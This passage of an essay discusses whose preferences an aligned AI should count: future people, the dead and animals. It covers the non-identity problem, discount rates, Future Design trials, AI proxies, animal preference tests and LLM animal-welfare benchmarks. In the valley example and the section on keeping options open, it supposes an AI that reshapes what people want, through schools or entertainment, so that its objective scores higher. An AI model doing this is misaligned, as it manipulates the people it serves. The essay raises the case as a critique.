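In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggested counting only humans at first and letting the majority's idealised wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He acknowledged that the same procedure could let a selfish 80% disenfranchise the other 20%.

Chimpanzees could not vote to be included, but if designers included them from the start, they could vote against being removed. The groups that designers start with therefore have an advantage. Yudkowsky treats including animals as the choice that is hard to reverse, but excluding them may be just as hard to reverse if the people who benefit from their exclusion have to approve the change. Including animals that turn out not to matter would also deny people some of what they wanted, while excluding animals that do matter could mean suffering that no later vote can undo.

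Designers could start with human voters but forbid the AI to cause severe suffering to anything that may be sentient. Yudkowsky refused to write even a bill of rights into the initial design, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, but a ban on torture seems unlikely to be one of those mistakes.

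## How can the preferences of future people be counted?

A ban on severe suffering could protect future people without anyone knowing what they want. But for most decisions that affect them, such as whether to replace a forest with a town, it matters which they would prefer. Baum points out that the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so people not yet born may vastly outnumber those alive now.

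Nobody can survey or observe people who don't exist yet, whereas living people who haven't been asked already have preferences that a survey could find. Today's choices also help determine who future people will be and what they will want.

### Choices that decide who will exist

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit discusses a girl who decides to have a child while she is very young. Her friends tell her to wait, for the child's sake. But if she waits, she will have a different child. The son she has by not waiting would otherwise never have been born, so her decision is not worse for him unless his life is so wretched that it is worse than nothing.

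A whole society's choices can also affect who will exist. A new energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it. Parfit imagines a Risky Policy that slightly raises living standards for two centuries and causes a catastrophe later. The victims would not have existed without the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off.

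Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to a conflict with the person-affecting intuition, the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. An AI that compared each person's life under the two policies would find that none of the victims had lost anything.

Parfit did not want this to make anyone care less about the future. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) recounts that he even asked whether people discussing social policy should pretend that the Risky Policy is against the interests of future people. He also proposed a principle that requires no pretence. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The Risky Policy has the worse outcome under this principle, which applies whether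 or not the two groups have any members in common.

But the principle needs a measure of how well off each group is. If that measure is how far people get what they want, whoever chooses the policy also influences the measure.

### Producing people who are easy to please

Suppose an AI advises on the future of a wooded valley where 1,000 people will live in 200 years, whatever happens. If the valley stays wild, its residents will grow up wanting wilderness and will mostly have it. If a town replaces the woods, its residents will be content without them. Each person's preferences have a total strength of 100.

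| Policy | Satisfied, per person | Frustrated, per person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Build | 93 | 7 | 86 |

An AI that maximises satisfaction minus frustration would build the town, because building scores 86,000 and not building scores 80,000. The score is higher because the town's residents want something easier to supply, not because they get more of what the others wanted. The AI could then do the same in the next valley, and each step would count as an improvement as long as the people who grew up afterwards missed nothing.

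Building towns is also a slow way to raise the total. An AI with influence over schools or entertainment could raise it faster by encouraging strong desires for things that are already plentiful. For example, people who longed every night for the sun to rise would have that desire satisfied every morning.

When a recommender system changes what a living user wants, her earlier preferences at least give a reason to object. The people of the town never wanted anything else, so they have no earlier preferences that could give such a reason.

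Baum describes a similar problem with "posthumans", people whom technology has changed until they are no longer quite human. Whether an AI gives them standing would help determine whether they come to exist. Humanity may well prefer to stay as it is, and in one poll most Americans opposed several kinds of enhancement. If only humans have standing, the AI might therefore ensure that no posthumans ever exist. If possible posthumans also have standing, the AI would weigh their desire to exist against the human desire to stay human.

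### Counting only frustration

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the philosopher Christoph Fehige argues that creating a satisfied preference does no good because, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having it. As he puts it, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

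On this view, an AI gains nothing by creating people who love sunrises, or by giving a living person a new taste and then satisfying it. But an AI that minimised frustration would still replace the wild valley with the town, because frustration is 10 per person if the valley stays wild and 7 if the town is built. Frustration would be even lower if the residents had only a few modest wishes, all of them granted.

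On Fehige's view, a valley would be best with no residents, because almost every life contains some frustrated preference. Fehige's defenders can answer that ending humanity would frustrate people alive now, who want it to continue. That helps only if their frustration outweighs all the frustration in later lives, which could continue for billions of years.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

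Another way to remove the incentive is to count only people who will exist whichever policy the AI chooses. The contented townspeople would exist only if the town were built, so their contentment would not count as a reason to build it.

Nobody who will live in the valley in 200 years meets this condition. The AI would consider only the effects on people who are already alive or who will be born regardless. It would build if building gave each of them a slightly better view, and it would choose the Risky Policy for its slightly higher living standards. The rule could make an exception for lives that are worse than nothing, but most victims of the Risky Policy would have lives worth living and would still not count.

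### Counting needs or opportunities

The AI could also consider what future people will need or be able to do, instead of what they will want. Whoever lives in the valley will need clean water, food and protection from disease, and would benefit from a wide choice of ways to live. An AI following this rule would have no reason to produce people with convenient tastes, since a resident who doesn't mind dirty water needs clean water just as much. It would probably conserve the woods, because later residents could clear them in a few years but could not quickly grow them back.

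Somebody alive today has to write the list of needs and opportunities, and may include wilderness because she loves it herself. In the example, conserving the woods also leaves each resident with 3 fewer units of satisfaction and 3 more of frustration. A defender of preferences will ask why contented townspeople should count as deprived.

The rule also doesn't settle how many people there should be. If the AI maximises the total needs it meets, it will favour a huge population with barely tolerable lives over a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called the corresponding result about welfare the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several theories that avoid the non-identity problem lead to it. If the AI instead minimises unmet needs, it will again favour the empty valley, where there is nobody to have them.

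For decisions that hardly affect the size of the population, though, counting needs and opportunities has the least serious drawbacks of these replies. It implies that the Risky Policy is wrong and does not reward anyone for changing what people want. It also requires much less guesswork, because we know far more about whether people in 2226 will need water than about whether they will like forests.

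### Can an AI learn how much the future matters?

An AI could try to learn from present people how much weight to give the future, but its usual data are badly suited to this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) observes that developers rely heavily on conversation ratings, pairwise comparisons and other signs of immediate satisfaction, which may not reflect what benefits even the same user over time.

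Economists have studied directly how people trade the present against the future, and the review Baum cites found annual discount rates from −6% to infinity. Over long periods, small differences within that range become huge. At an annual rate r, one death now counts as much as (1 + r)^200 deaths in 200 years:

- At 1%, one death now counts as much as 7 deaths then.
- At 5%, it counts as much as about 17,000.
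- At −6%, the comparison reverses, and one death then counts as much as about 240,000 now.
- At an infinite rate, deaths in the future don't count at all.

The estimates vary partly because people's answers depend on more than impatience. People may doubt that a later payment will arrive, or expect inflation to reduce its value; participants in one study had lived through three-digit inflation. In a 1995 study, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% chose the immediate payment. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, 39% chose the earlier one. An AI that saw only the answers to the first question would have attributed many choices to impatience when they reflected a preference for certainty.

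The larger problem is that these studies mostly ask people about their own money or health. Someone who wants $100 today rather than next year hasn't told us whether a stranger's death matters less because it will happen in 2226. Researchers could ask about that directly, but they would learn how much people today care about the future, which may be much less than they should.

Language models have no settled discount rate of their own to use as a default. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted later money more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire on newer models and found that they discounted it less steeply. With a reward d days away valued at 1/(1 + kd) of its full amount, k was 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini and 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 180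 days is worth $78 today to the models and $30 to the people. Asking two smaller models to answer as heroin users raised their k by about 60%, so the discount rate also depends on whom the model is imitating.

### Guardians and imaginary residents

If nobody can measure future people's preferences, someone could still speak for future people, and a few countries have made this an official job. Israel's parliament had a Commission for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had a separate ombudsman for future generations from 2008 to 2011. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but can't veto anything. Because future people can't vote, they couldn't oppose Israel's decision to let its commission lapse or Hungary's decision to reduce its ombudsman to a deputy.

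Such guardians mostly argue about debt, pollution and climate, where it is fairly clear what would harm people. A Japanese method called Future Design goes further and asks ordinary citizens to speak as future residents. Saijo's overview of the method, *Future Design* (2018), describes laboratory experiments, field trials and work with local governments. In the first laboratory experiment, groups with a member playing an "imaginary future generation" were willing to leave resources for later groups even though this reduced their own pay.

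The best-known trials took place in Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan. In an early trial, groups of residents representing the present negotiated a common plan with groups representing the future. Those speaking for the future mostly wanted to build on what the town already had, while those speaking for the present wanted to solve current problems. The two sides clashed at first but reached agreement.

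In a second trial, in 2017, 26 residents played both parts. The researchers had written to 1,000 people chosen at random and took the first 26 who accepted. In four groups, the residents discussed public housing or other public buildings over three sessions:

1. In January, they planned for 2050 as themselves.
2. In February, they put on festival coats, imagined that they had travelled to 2050 at their present age, and argued for the people living there.
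3. In March, they chose which point of view to take, then had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation.

The questionnaires and worksheets showed a clear shift in perspective, and the researchers concluded that people could hold the present and future points of view at the same time. But every group took the two roles in the same order, and no group spoke as itself in all three sessions, so some of the shift might have come from discussing the subject for longer. Only 20 people answered the final questionnaire, and those who dropped out may have been less impressed.

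A 2019 trial in the city of Suita suggests that taking the role of a future resident may help people who don't usually think this way. In *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making*, Hara, Naya and colleagues (2023) found that participants' disposition to think critically influenced their perceptions when they spoke as the present generation, but apparently not when they spoke as future residents. Local governments have found the method useful enough to keep. According to FDSD, a charity that promotes democracy and sustainable development, the method has influenced planning in Kyoto, Suita, Uji and Yahaba, and Yahaba now has a Future Strategy Office.

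These results are good evidence that the exercise makes people take the future more seriously, but they aren't evidence that a resident in a festival coat knows what people in 2050 will want. She still has her own tastes, so if she were speaking for the wooded valley, she would probably defend the woods because she likes them herself.

### AI systems as proxies

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, propose that AI systems, if designed thoughtfully, could speak for future generations and the natural environment in collective decisions. In the closest trial so far, Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, had a language model speak for living people who were absent from an assembly of 19 students discussing how to make their campus greener.

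The system transcribed each group's discussion, invented three people whom the decision might affect, and wrote objections they might raise. Several of these invented people owned small businesses near the campus, and the students added questions about the cost to such businesses to their list for a panel of experts. The students found the system good at starting discussions, though some of its questions were too general. One student warned that it could be a "poor substitute" for bringing in different people. The assembly could have avoided that risk for local shop owners by inviting one.

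*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes a delegate, who votes as the people she represents would vote, from a trustee, who does what she thinks is best for them. Researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their answers with those of real people. People living in 2226 can't provide answers for comparison, so an AI speaking for them can only be a trustee. It may also fail to anticipate how values will change. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) questions how well language models can represent such changes, because their training texts come from particular present-day cultures.

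### How would anyone notice a proxy's mistakes?

A simulation of living people can fail in ways that only a comparison with those people reveals. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built artificial citizens from a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The agents appeared to deliberate, exchanging arguments and often changing their positions, but in five of the six models, agents who never saw each other's arguments ended up with nearly the same average mix of opinions. The researchers could also compare each stage with what the real panel had said, which is impossible for a simulated panel of people from 2226.

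The closest available check on a proxy for future people is to test it on the past. Designers could train a model only on texts written before 1950, ask it to predict what people in 2000 would want, and compare its answers with surveys from that year. If it predicted that people in 2000 would want wives to obey their husbands, the designers would know not to trust it very far. A good score would be encouraging but not conclusive, since people may change in different ways over the next fifty years than they did between 1950 and 2000.

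The test also covers only the future that actually happened. Suppose one proxy for the valley predicts that future residents will be happy in a town, and another predicts that they will miss the woods. The AI acts on the first and builds the town. Two centuries later, the residents are happy there, so the first proxy was apparently right. But if the AI had acted on the second and kept the woods, the residents would have loved them and dreaded losing them, and the second proxy would have looked right instead.

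Mistakes of fact are easier to catch, because if a proxy wrongly predicts that the valley will not flood, a flood will eventually expose the error. This is another reason to ask proxies about needs and risks, and to give little weight to what they say about tastes.

### Keeping options open

An AI could try to leave decisions to future people instead of predicting what they will want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that even if everyone agreed on an AI's values today, public attitudes and laws would change, so designers may need to ask affected people again at intervals and update the system. Future people could then express their own preferences, but this works only if earlier decisions have left them options to choose between.

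Suppose conserving the woods is worth 80 to a future resident who wants them and 70 to one who doesn't, since her generation can still build, but late. A town is worth 30 to a resident who wants woods and 86 to one who doesn't. If there is an even chance that she will want them, then

conserving is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75

building is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 86 = 58.

So the AI should keep the woods. But the chance also depends on the decision. If 90% of people who grow up near woods want them, and only 10% of those who grow up in a town do, then

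conserving is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79

building is worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 86 = 80.4.

The town is now narrowly the better option, because building it removes most of the people who would have regretted it. An AI that keeps options open only to satisfy future preferences will stop keeping them open whenever it can shape those preferences instead. To prevent this, designers would have to value future people's freedom to choose for its own sake, as in the appeal to opportunities.

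A sensible compromise between locking in present values and keeping options open is to entrench a few bans on grave harm and otherwise avoid what later generations could not undo. Some options are not worth keeping open, and few people would want a constitution that made it easy to bring back slavery. But an AI that had locked in the ordinary opinions of 1800 would have protected slavery as thoroughly as a lock-in today would protect its abolition, and its designers might have been just as confident. Present people would still give something up under the compromise, since those who want houses in the valley now would have to build them elsewhere.

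### Do the preferences of the dead count?

Suppose a woman spends thirty years protecting a wood and leaves it to a trust, which sells it to a developer the week after her funeral. On Heathwood's simple theory of welfare, the sale does her no harm, because getting or failing to get something affects a person's welfare only if she wants it at the time. In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), George Pitcher argued that such a sale does harm the woman as she was when alive, because it makes it true that she was working all along for something that would fail. Even if Pitcher is wrong, living people have a reason to honour wills, since they want others to honour theirs.

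The preferences of the dead are much easier to measure than those of future people. The woman was a particular person, and her letters and will record what she wanted. No policy can change who she was or give her preferences that are easier to satisfy, so an AI has nothing to gain by trying.

Someone who has died can't change her mind. If she left land to be kept as a wood and a disease kills every tree, nobody can ask her whether she would rather have a meadow or a hospital there. A man who left money in 1890 for a school that admitted only white boys might or might not be ashamed of it if he were alive now. An AI could estimate what he would want if he knew more, but he could never confirm or reject the estimate.

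The number of dead people is a further difficulty. Roughly 100 billion people have died and about 8 billion are alive today, so if every preference about how society should be run counted equally, the dead would always outvote the living. Thomas Jefferson objected to this kind of rule in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living. His objection is strong for laws and customs but weaker for a person's own projects. For example, the woman's wishes can give the trust a reason to keep her wood without giving her any say in how strangers plan their towns.

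## What can be learned of what animals want?

Animals leave no wills, but researchers can watch them make choices, which is impossible with the dead and the unborn. An AI would need this evidence whether it gave animals standing of their own or only served people who care about them.

A hen chooses between places and works harder to reach some things than others, even if she never judges that one thing is better than another. But what an animal chooses, how much it wants that thing and how well it fares don't always match. A dog may choose chocolate over its usual food and want it badly, even though chocolate can kill dogs.

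### Testing what animals want

In a choice test, researchers offer an animal two or more resources and record which it approaches faster or spends more time with. This ranks the resources, but *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* points out that such tests alone can't show how much the animal values each one. A hen that picks peat over sand may hardly care which she gets, or may dislike both.

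In consumer-demand tests, an animal has to press a lever, peck a key or push a weighted door to get something, and researchers increase the effort required in steps. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains the reasoning, which comes from economics. As the effort increases, animals go on getting nearly as much of a necessity but soon cut back on a luxury. Suppose heavier doors reduce a hen's daily visits to her food from 20 to 18 and her visits to a perch from 10 to 2. Food is then closer to a necessity for her than the perch is.

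Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, pioneered such tests on laying hens, which worked harder for food than for a mixture of sawdust and peat moss. *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling* reports a similar result for young meat chickens, using doors that weighed 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the median chick's body weight. The chicks pushed heavier doors to reach food than to reach bedding. They worked about equally hard for each of the four beddings, and didn't visit any one more often or stay on it longer. They apparently didn't mind which bedding they had, but wet, dirty litter can burn a chicken's feet whether or not the bird tries to avoid it.

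Researchers can check a demand test against signs of stress. In *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink* (2001), Georgia Mason and colleagues had 16 mink push through doors weighted with up to 1.25 kg, and the mink worked hardest to reach a pool where they could swim. When the researchers shut them out of the pool, the mink's levels of a stress hormone rose about as much as when they went without food. Together, the two measures are better evidence that the mink fared badly without a pool than either is alone.

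Counting visits can mislead, because the effort of entering may lead a bird to make fewer, longer visits. If it can stay as long as it likes once it has pushed the door, it may replace ten visits of 6 minutes with three of 20. Visits then fall by 70%, as they might for a luxury, but the bird still gets its full hour. The turkey researchers therefore recorded both the number of visits and the time spent.

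An animal that knows only one environment may also choose it because it is familiar. In *Do Hens Suffer in Battery Cages?* (1977), Dawkins let hens choose between a cage and an outdoor run. Hens used to the outdoors chose the run, while hens from cages tended to choose the cage at first and switched after spending some time in the run. A single test would have suggested that caged hens like cages, much as a single survey suggested that the widows of Singur were healthy.

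Hens clean their feathers by bathing in dust, and *Shedding a light on dustbathing preferences* notes that earlier experience may influence which material they prefer. But hens reared without any such material are just as motivated to dustbathe as hens reared with it. It is less clear how going without affects them. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* cites one report that it causes stress and another, by Widowski and Duncan, which suggests that dustbathing is a pleasure and not a need. A hen might push through a door to reach dust in either case, so her pushing wouldn't show whether she was escaping distress or seeking pleasure.

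Cognitive-bias tests try to measure mood more directly, on the idea that an animal in a bad mood expects the worst, as people do. In a 2004 experiment, Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl taught rats that pressing a lever after one tone brought food, and that after another tone they had to leave the lever alone to avoid an unpleasant noise. When the researchers played tones in between, rats living in unpredictable conditions were slower and less likely to press, as if they expected the noise. But a rat may also press less because it isn't hungry, or because it has learned that the middle tones bring nothing. The test also only compares groups, so it can suggest that one group is gloomier than another but not whether either is miserable or content.

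### Fitting a reward function to mice

In principle, inverse reinforcement learning could replace a separate test for each resource. When Ng and Russell introduced the method, they gave modelling human and animal learning as one of two reasons for inferring rewards, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applied the method to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 possible positions, one of which had water. Two groups of ten mice moved freely for seven hours, and the researchers had restricted one group's water beforehand. They used about 200 paths from each group. The program modelled each mouse as switching between several intentions, each with its own reward function, and estimated both the functions and the switches. In the results, the thirsty mice first headed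 for the water and then gradually returned to the entrance. The other mice showed two patterns, which the researchers labelled "exploring" and "tired".

Knowing which mice were thirsty gives some reason to trust this result. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a different check, with mice that explored an arena with nothing to earn. The rewards it inferred from their movements had a correlation of about 0.3 with their levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. This is a weak link, in which one measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

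Dopamine is also better evidence of wanting than of enjoyment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still made their usual expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar. So even a perfect correlation with dopamine would not show that a mouse was doing well.

The mathematics leaves a further gap. Suppose a mouse at a fork follows the Bradley-Terry rule and chooses left with probability

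P(left) = σ(β(R_left − R_right)),

where R is the reward on each side and β measures how consistently the mouse picks the better one. As with scores for chatbot answers, only the difference matters, so rewards of 2 for water and 0 for an empty corridor predict exactly the same choices as rewards of −8 and −10. In the first case the mouse is enjoying itself, while in the second everything in the maze is awful and the water is slightly less so. Doubling the rewards and halving β doesn't change the predictions either. The fitted function therefore has no zero to separate a good life from a bad one, and no fixed unit. Researchers would have to supply both from elsewhere, for example by checking whether fitted rewards predict injuries, stress and mood in the same animals.

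### Comparing one species with another

To weigh a hen's interests against those of a shrimp or a person, an AI needs a scale with the same zero and the same unit for all of them, and an estimate of how likely each species is to feel anything. Demand tests, which measure how hard an animal will work for something, don't provide such a scale. If a hen pushes her own weight to reach a nest and a pig pushes half its weight to reach straw, the hen doesn't necessarily want the nest more than the pig wants the straw, because a unit of effort may be less of a burden to her.

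In 2023, Bob Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to build a common scale. They assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and used dozens of behavioural and physical traits to estimate how intense each species' experiences can be compared with a human's. Their central estimates were about 0.33 of the human level for chickens and 0.03 for shrimp. The plausible range for chickens ran from almost zero to nearly 0.9, so two people who accept the method could still disagree a hundredfold about how much weight to give a hen's pain.

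These differences matter a great deal because so many animals are affected. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals and kill over 100 billion farmed fish each year. If each of those 170 billion animals counted for a twentieth of a person, together they would count for 8.5 billion people, more than are alive today.

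That calculation exaggerates because it compares a year's deaths with the number of people alive at one moment. Meat chickens commonly live about six weeks. If all 70 billion farm animals lived that long, about 8 billion would be alive at any time, roughly one per person. But the same problem arises with insects, which number about 10 quintillion (a 1 followed by 19 zeros) by a common rough estimate. If each counted for a billionth of a person, insects would still outweigh humanity, and an AI that maximised the total would act mostly for their benefit. An error in such a small weight could therefore determine everything the AI did.

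Many decisions don't require a common scale. An AI choosing between two floors for the same hens only has to compare how each floor affects them. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue for preventing harm to animals where this does not involve significant costs. That rule needs only a rough comparison, because a large harm to many birds outweighs a few pence on almost any scale that gives birds some weight.

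### How current AI systems treat animals

Tests of how language models treat animals have changed quickly. The first AnimalHarmBench, from 2025, combined 50 species with 50 general scenarios and measured whether a model's answers increased the risk of harm. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* describes a bias in the original, which marked models down for helping with illegal rescues but treated lawful intensive farming as neutral, so a model could score well by deferring to the law.

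The second version, now called ANIMA, has 26 questions in English. Another language model judges the answers against criteria such as whether they acknowledge evidence of sentience and offer cheap ways to reduce harm. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. It is hard to tell whether those scores are good, because even a model told to regard animals as machines can score above the middle of the scale. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* had one model, Qwen3-32B, play an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", who holds that view, and it scored about 0.56. The same model scored 0.79 with no role and about 0.84 when it played an opponent of all discrimination by species. The three scores were in a sensible order but covered only a small part of the scale.

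The criteria also contain moral opinions. One answer lost marks for putting a wild boar's rescue ahead of a farmed pig's on the grounds that losing the boar would do more ecological damage. A reader of the Sentient Futures post couldn't see what was prejudiced about that reasoning.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested whether models recognise speciesism, or discrimination by species, and separately whether they condemn it. They gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. The models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classed 49% of the statements about fur as wrong and 28% of those about meat, which roughly follows Western custom. In a separate comparison with people, models scored slightly lower for speciesism on a questionnaire but more often chose to save one human over several animals.

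*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stick to what they say. In 1,088 conversations, a user asked an everyday question, then asked about welfare directly, and then argued against the model's answer three times. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they kept their position. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76, GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 and Gemini Flash Lite scored 0.31. The average score was 0.60 for pets, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates. But when the researchers changed only the species, the difference was just 0.027, so much of that ranking may come from the different scenarios in which each group of animals appears. Three experts who scored some of the conversations by hand barely agreed.

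A model's actions may matter more than its statements. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models booking tools and requests that never mentioned animals. One request was for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided harm 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%.

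The test made the harmful option the best match for the request, so an agent that ignored animals and always booked the best match would score close to zero. These scores therefore don't show that the models are worse than indifferent. When the models were told that they worked for a company that favours what is good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48. The models could take animals into account, but mostly didn't unless the instructions gave them a reason.

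Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values to weigh, and counts harm to non-human beings against an action. It also warns against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and none of its absolute prohibitions specifically concerns animals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk, according to *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a summary by the makers of the booking test.

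### Should training correct for people's low concern?

Animals can't rate answers, so a model trained on human feedback learns about their interests only through people. Ordinary training may also weaken concern for animals that the model already has. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small Llama model already trained on 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. Its ANIMA score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after further training on examples of helpful answers, but rose to 65.2% after training on programming examples instead. When they used reinforcement learning with a reward model, the score was 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after programming training.

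The study tested only one model, and the researchers' group helped create the benchmark. ANIMA also penalises short answers, so a model that had learned to be brief could lose points without giving animals any less weight. The results are suggestive, but they don't show that human raters taught the model to be indifferent to animals.

Some researchers want developers to correct for such effects. In an earlier paper, Tse and the philosopher Peter Singer discussed Wu and Lin's proposal to teach machines ethics from human behaviour. The proposal assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time. Tse and Singer reject that assumption for the treatment of animals, since most people pay for farming that causes unnecessary harm. In their view, reproducing people's low concern for animals would be like training a system on the records of a biased court.

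The opposing worry is that AI companies would be the ones doing the correcting. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. A company that made its model care more about animals than its users do would likewise be pressing a contested view on millions of people, and another company could use the same justification to correct their views on religion. The company would also have to decide how far to go. Preference tests can show that hens want to dustbathe, but not how much people should pay for it.

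Reproducing people's concern for animals is not neutral either, because what people say in surveys conflicts with what they buy. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, which supplies most of the meat Americans buy. A model trained on purchases would show little concern for farm animals, while one trained on the survey would show a great deal. The developer has to choose between these sources, as Baum's designer did with the environmentalist who drives fast.

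Some corrections override people less than others. The travel agent could say in one sentence that the bulls die and that there is a flamenco show the same evening, then book whichever the customer picks. If the customer hadn't thought about the bulls, this informs her preference without replacing it. An agent that has to book without asking could choose the flamenco whenever the request fits both about equally well, since she would lose little. Neither rule helps the bull if she knows what happens to it and asks for the bullfight anyway. To protect the bull in that case, the agent would have to give its interests some weight that doesn't depend on what she wants.

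## What goes wrong when defective and missing preferences are combined?

An AI that gives the bull's interests a weight of their own must combine them with the preferences of the customer and everyone else. Some of those preferences rest on guesses or propaganda, and others are missing. How much harm these defects and gaps do depends partly on the rule for combining preferences, because some errors cancel out in a large group while others grow.

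### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem about adding up utilities in 1955. Applied to an AI acting for n people, it makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function u represents them.
2. The AI's ranking of gambles meets the same conditions, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the AI. If someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the AI prefers it too. This is the Pareto condition.

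The AI must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every weight above zero.

The Pareto condition makes the AI's valuation depend only on people's utilities. If the AI tosses a coin between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for the two, and the AI's must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant that affects no choice) has this property for every possible gamble.

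The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that people who dislike adding utilities should accept it anyway, since any other rule can lead an AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. The result is also fairly robust. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a rule which nearly satisfies the Pareto condition stays close to a weighted sum.

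But the theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling the numbers that represent Ann's preferences and halving her weight leaves the weighted total unchanged, so someone still has to compare her gains with other people's. Amartya Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to utilitarianism, because a function that represents someone's choices between gambles need not measure how well off she is (discussed in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018).

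When an AI combines preferences, it gives zero weight to anyone left off its list. If two options are equally good for everyone on the list, but one leaves an unlisted person worse off by 100, the AI ranks them equally. It treats her like a listed person who doesn't care which option it picks. Zero weight is right for someone who gave an answer without having a real preference (a non-attitude), but wrong for a hen or a villager whom nobody asked.

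### When the assumptions fail

People with different beliefs can all want the same thing for incompatible reasons. In an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two gentlemen are each so confident of winning a duel that both want to fight. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and staying at home at 0, and puts his own chance of winning at 85%. Then each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

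which is better than staying at home. But one of them will lose, so the total is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. The Pareto condition requires the AI to let them fight, while adding up utilities with any single estimate of the odds requires it to stop them.

Mongin (2017) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that society need not respect it. He and others proved that the conflict is general. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), if people disagree about probabilities, the Pareto condition leads to a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide everything.

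Gilboa and colleagues respond by applying the Pareto condition only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The AI then has to use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. This prevents the duel, but people can also agree on a probability because each lacks information the other has. For example, two engineers may be deciding whether to run a pump that fails only if both its seals are damaged. One has found the first seal damaged, the other has found the second damaged, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the remaining seal is damaged too. They agree that the risk of failure is 10% and vote to run the pump, although it is certain to fail. An AI should have people share what they know before it combines their preferences.

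Incomplete preferences cause a different problem, because someone who can't rank political freedom against material security has no single utility function to put into the sum. Suppose her gain from a policy could reasonably be anything from −3 to +5, and everyone else gains 1 in total. The total then lies between −2 and +6, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the AI should go ahead. A rater who has to pick one of two answers will make a definite choice, which hides the incompleteness.

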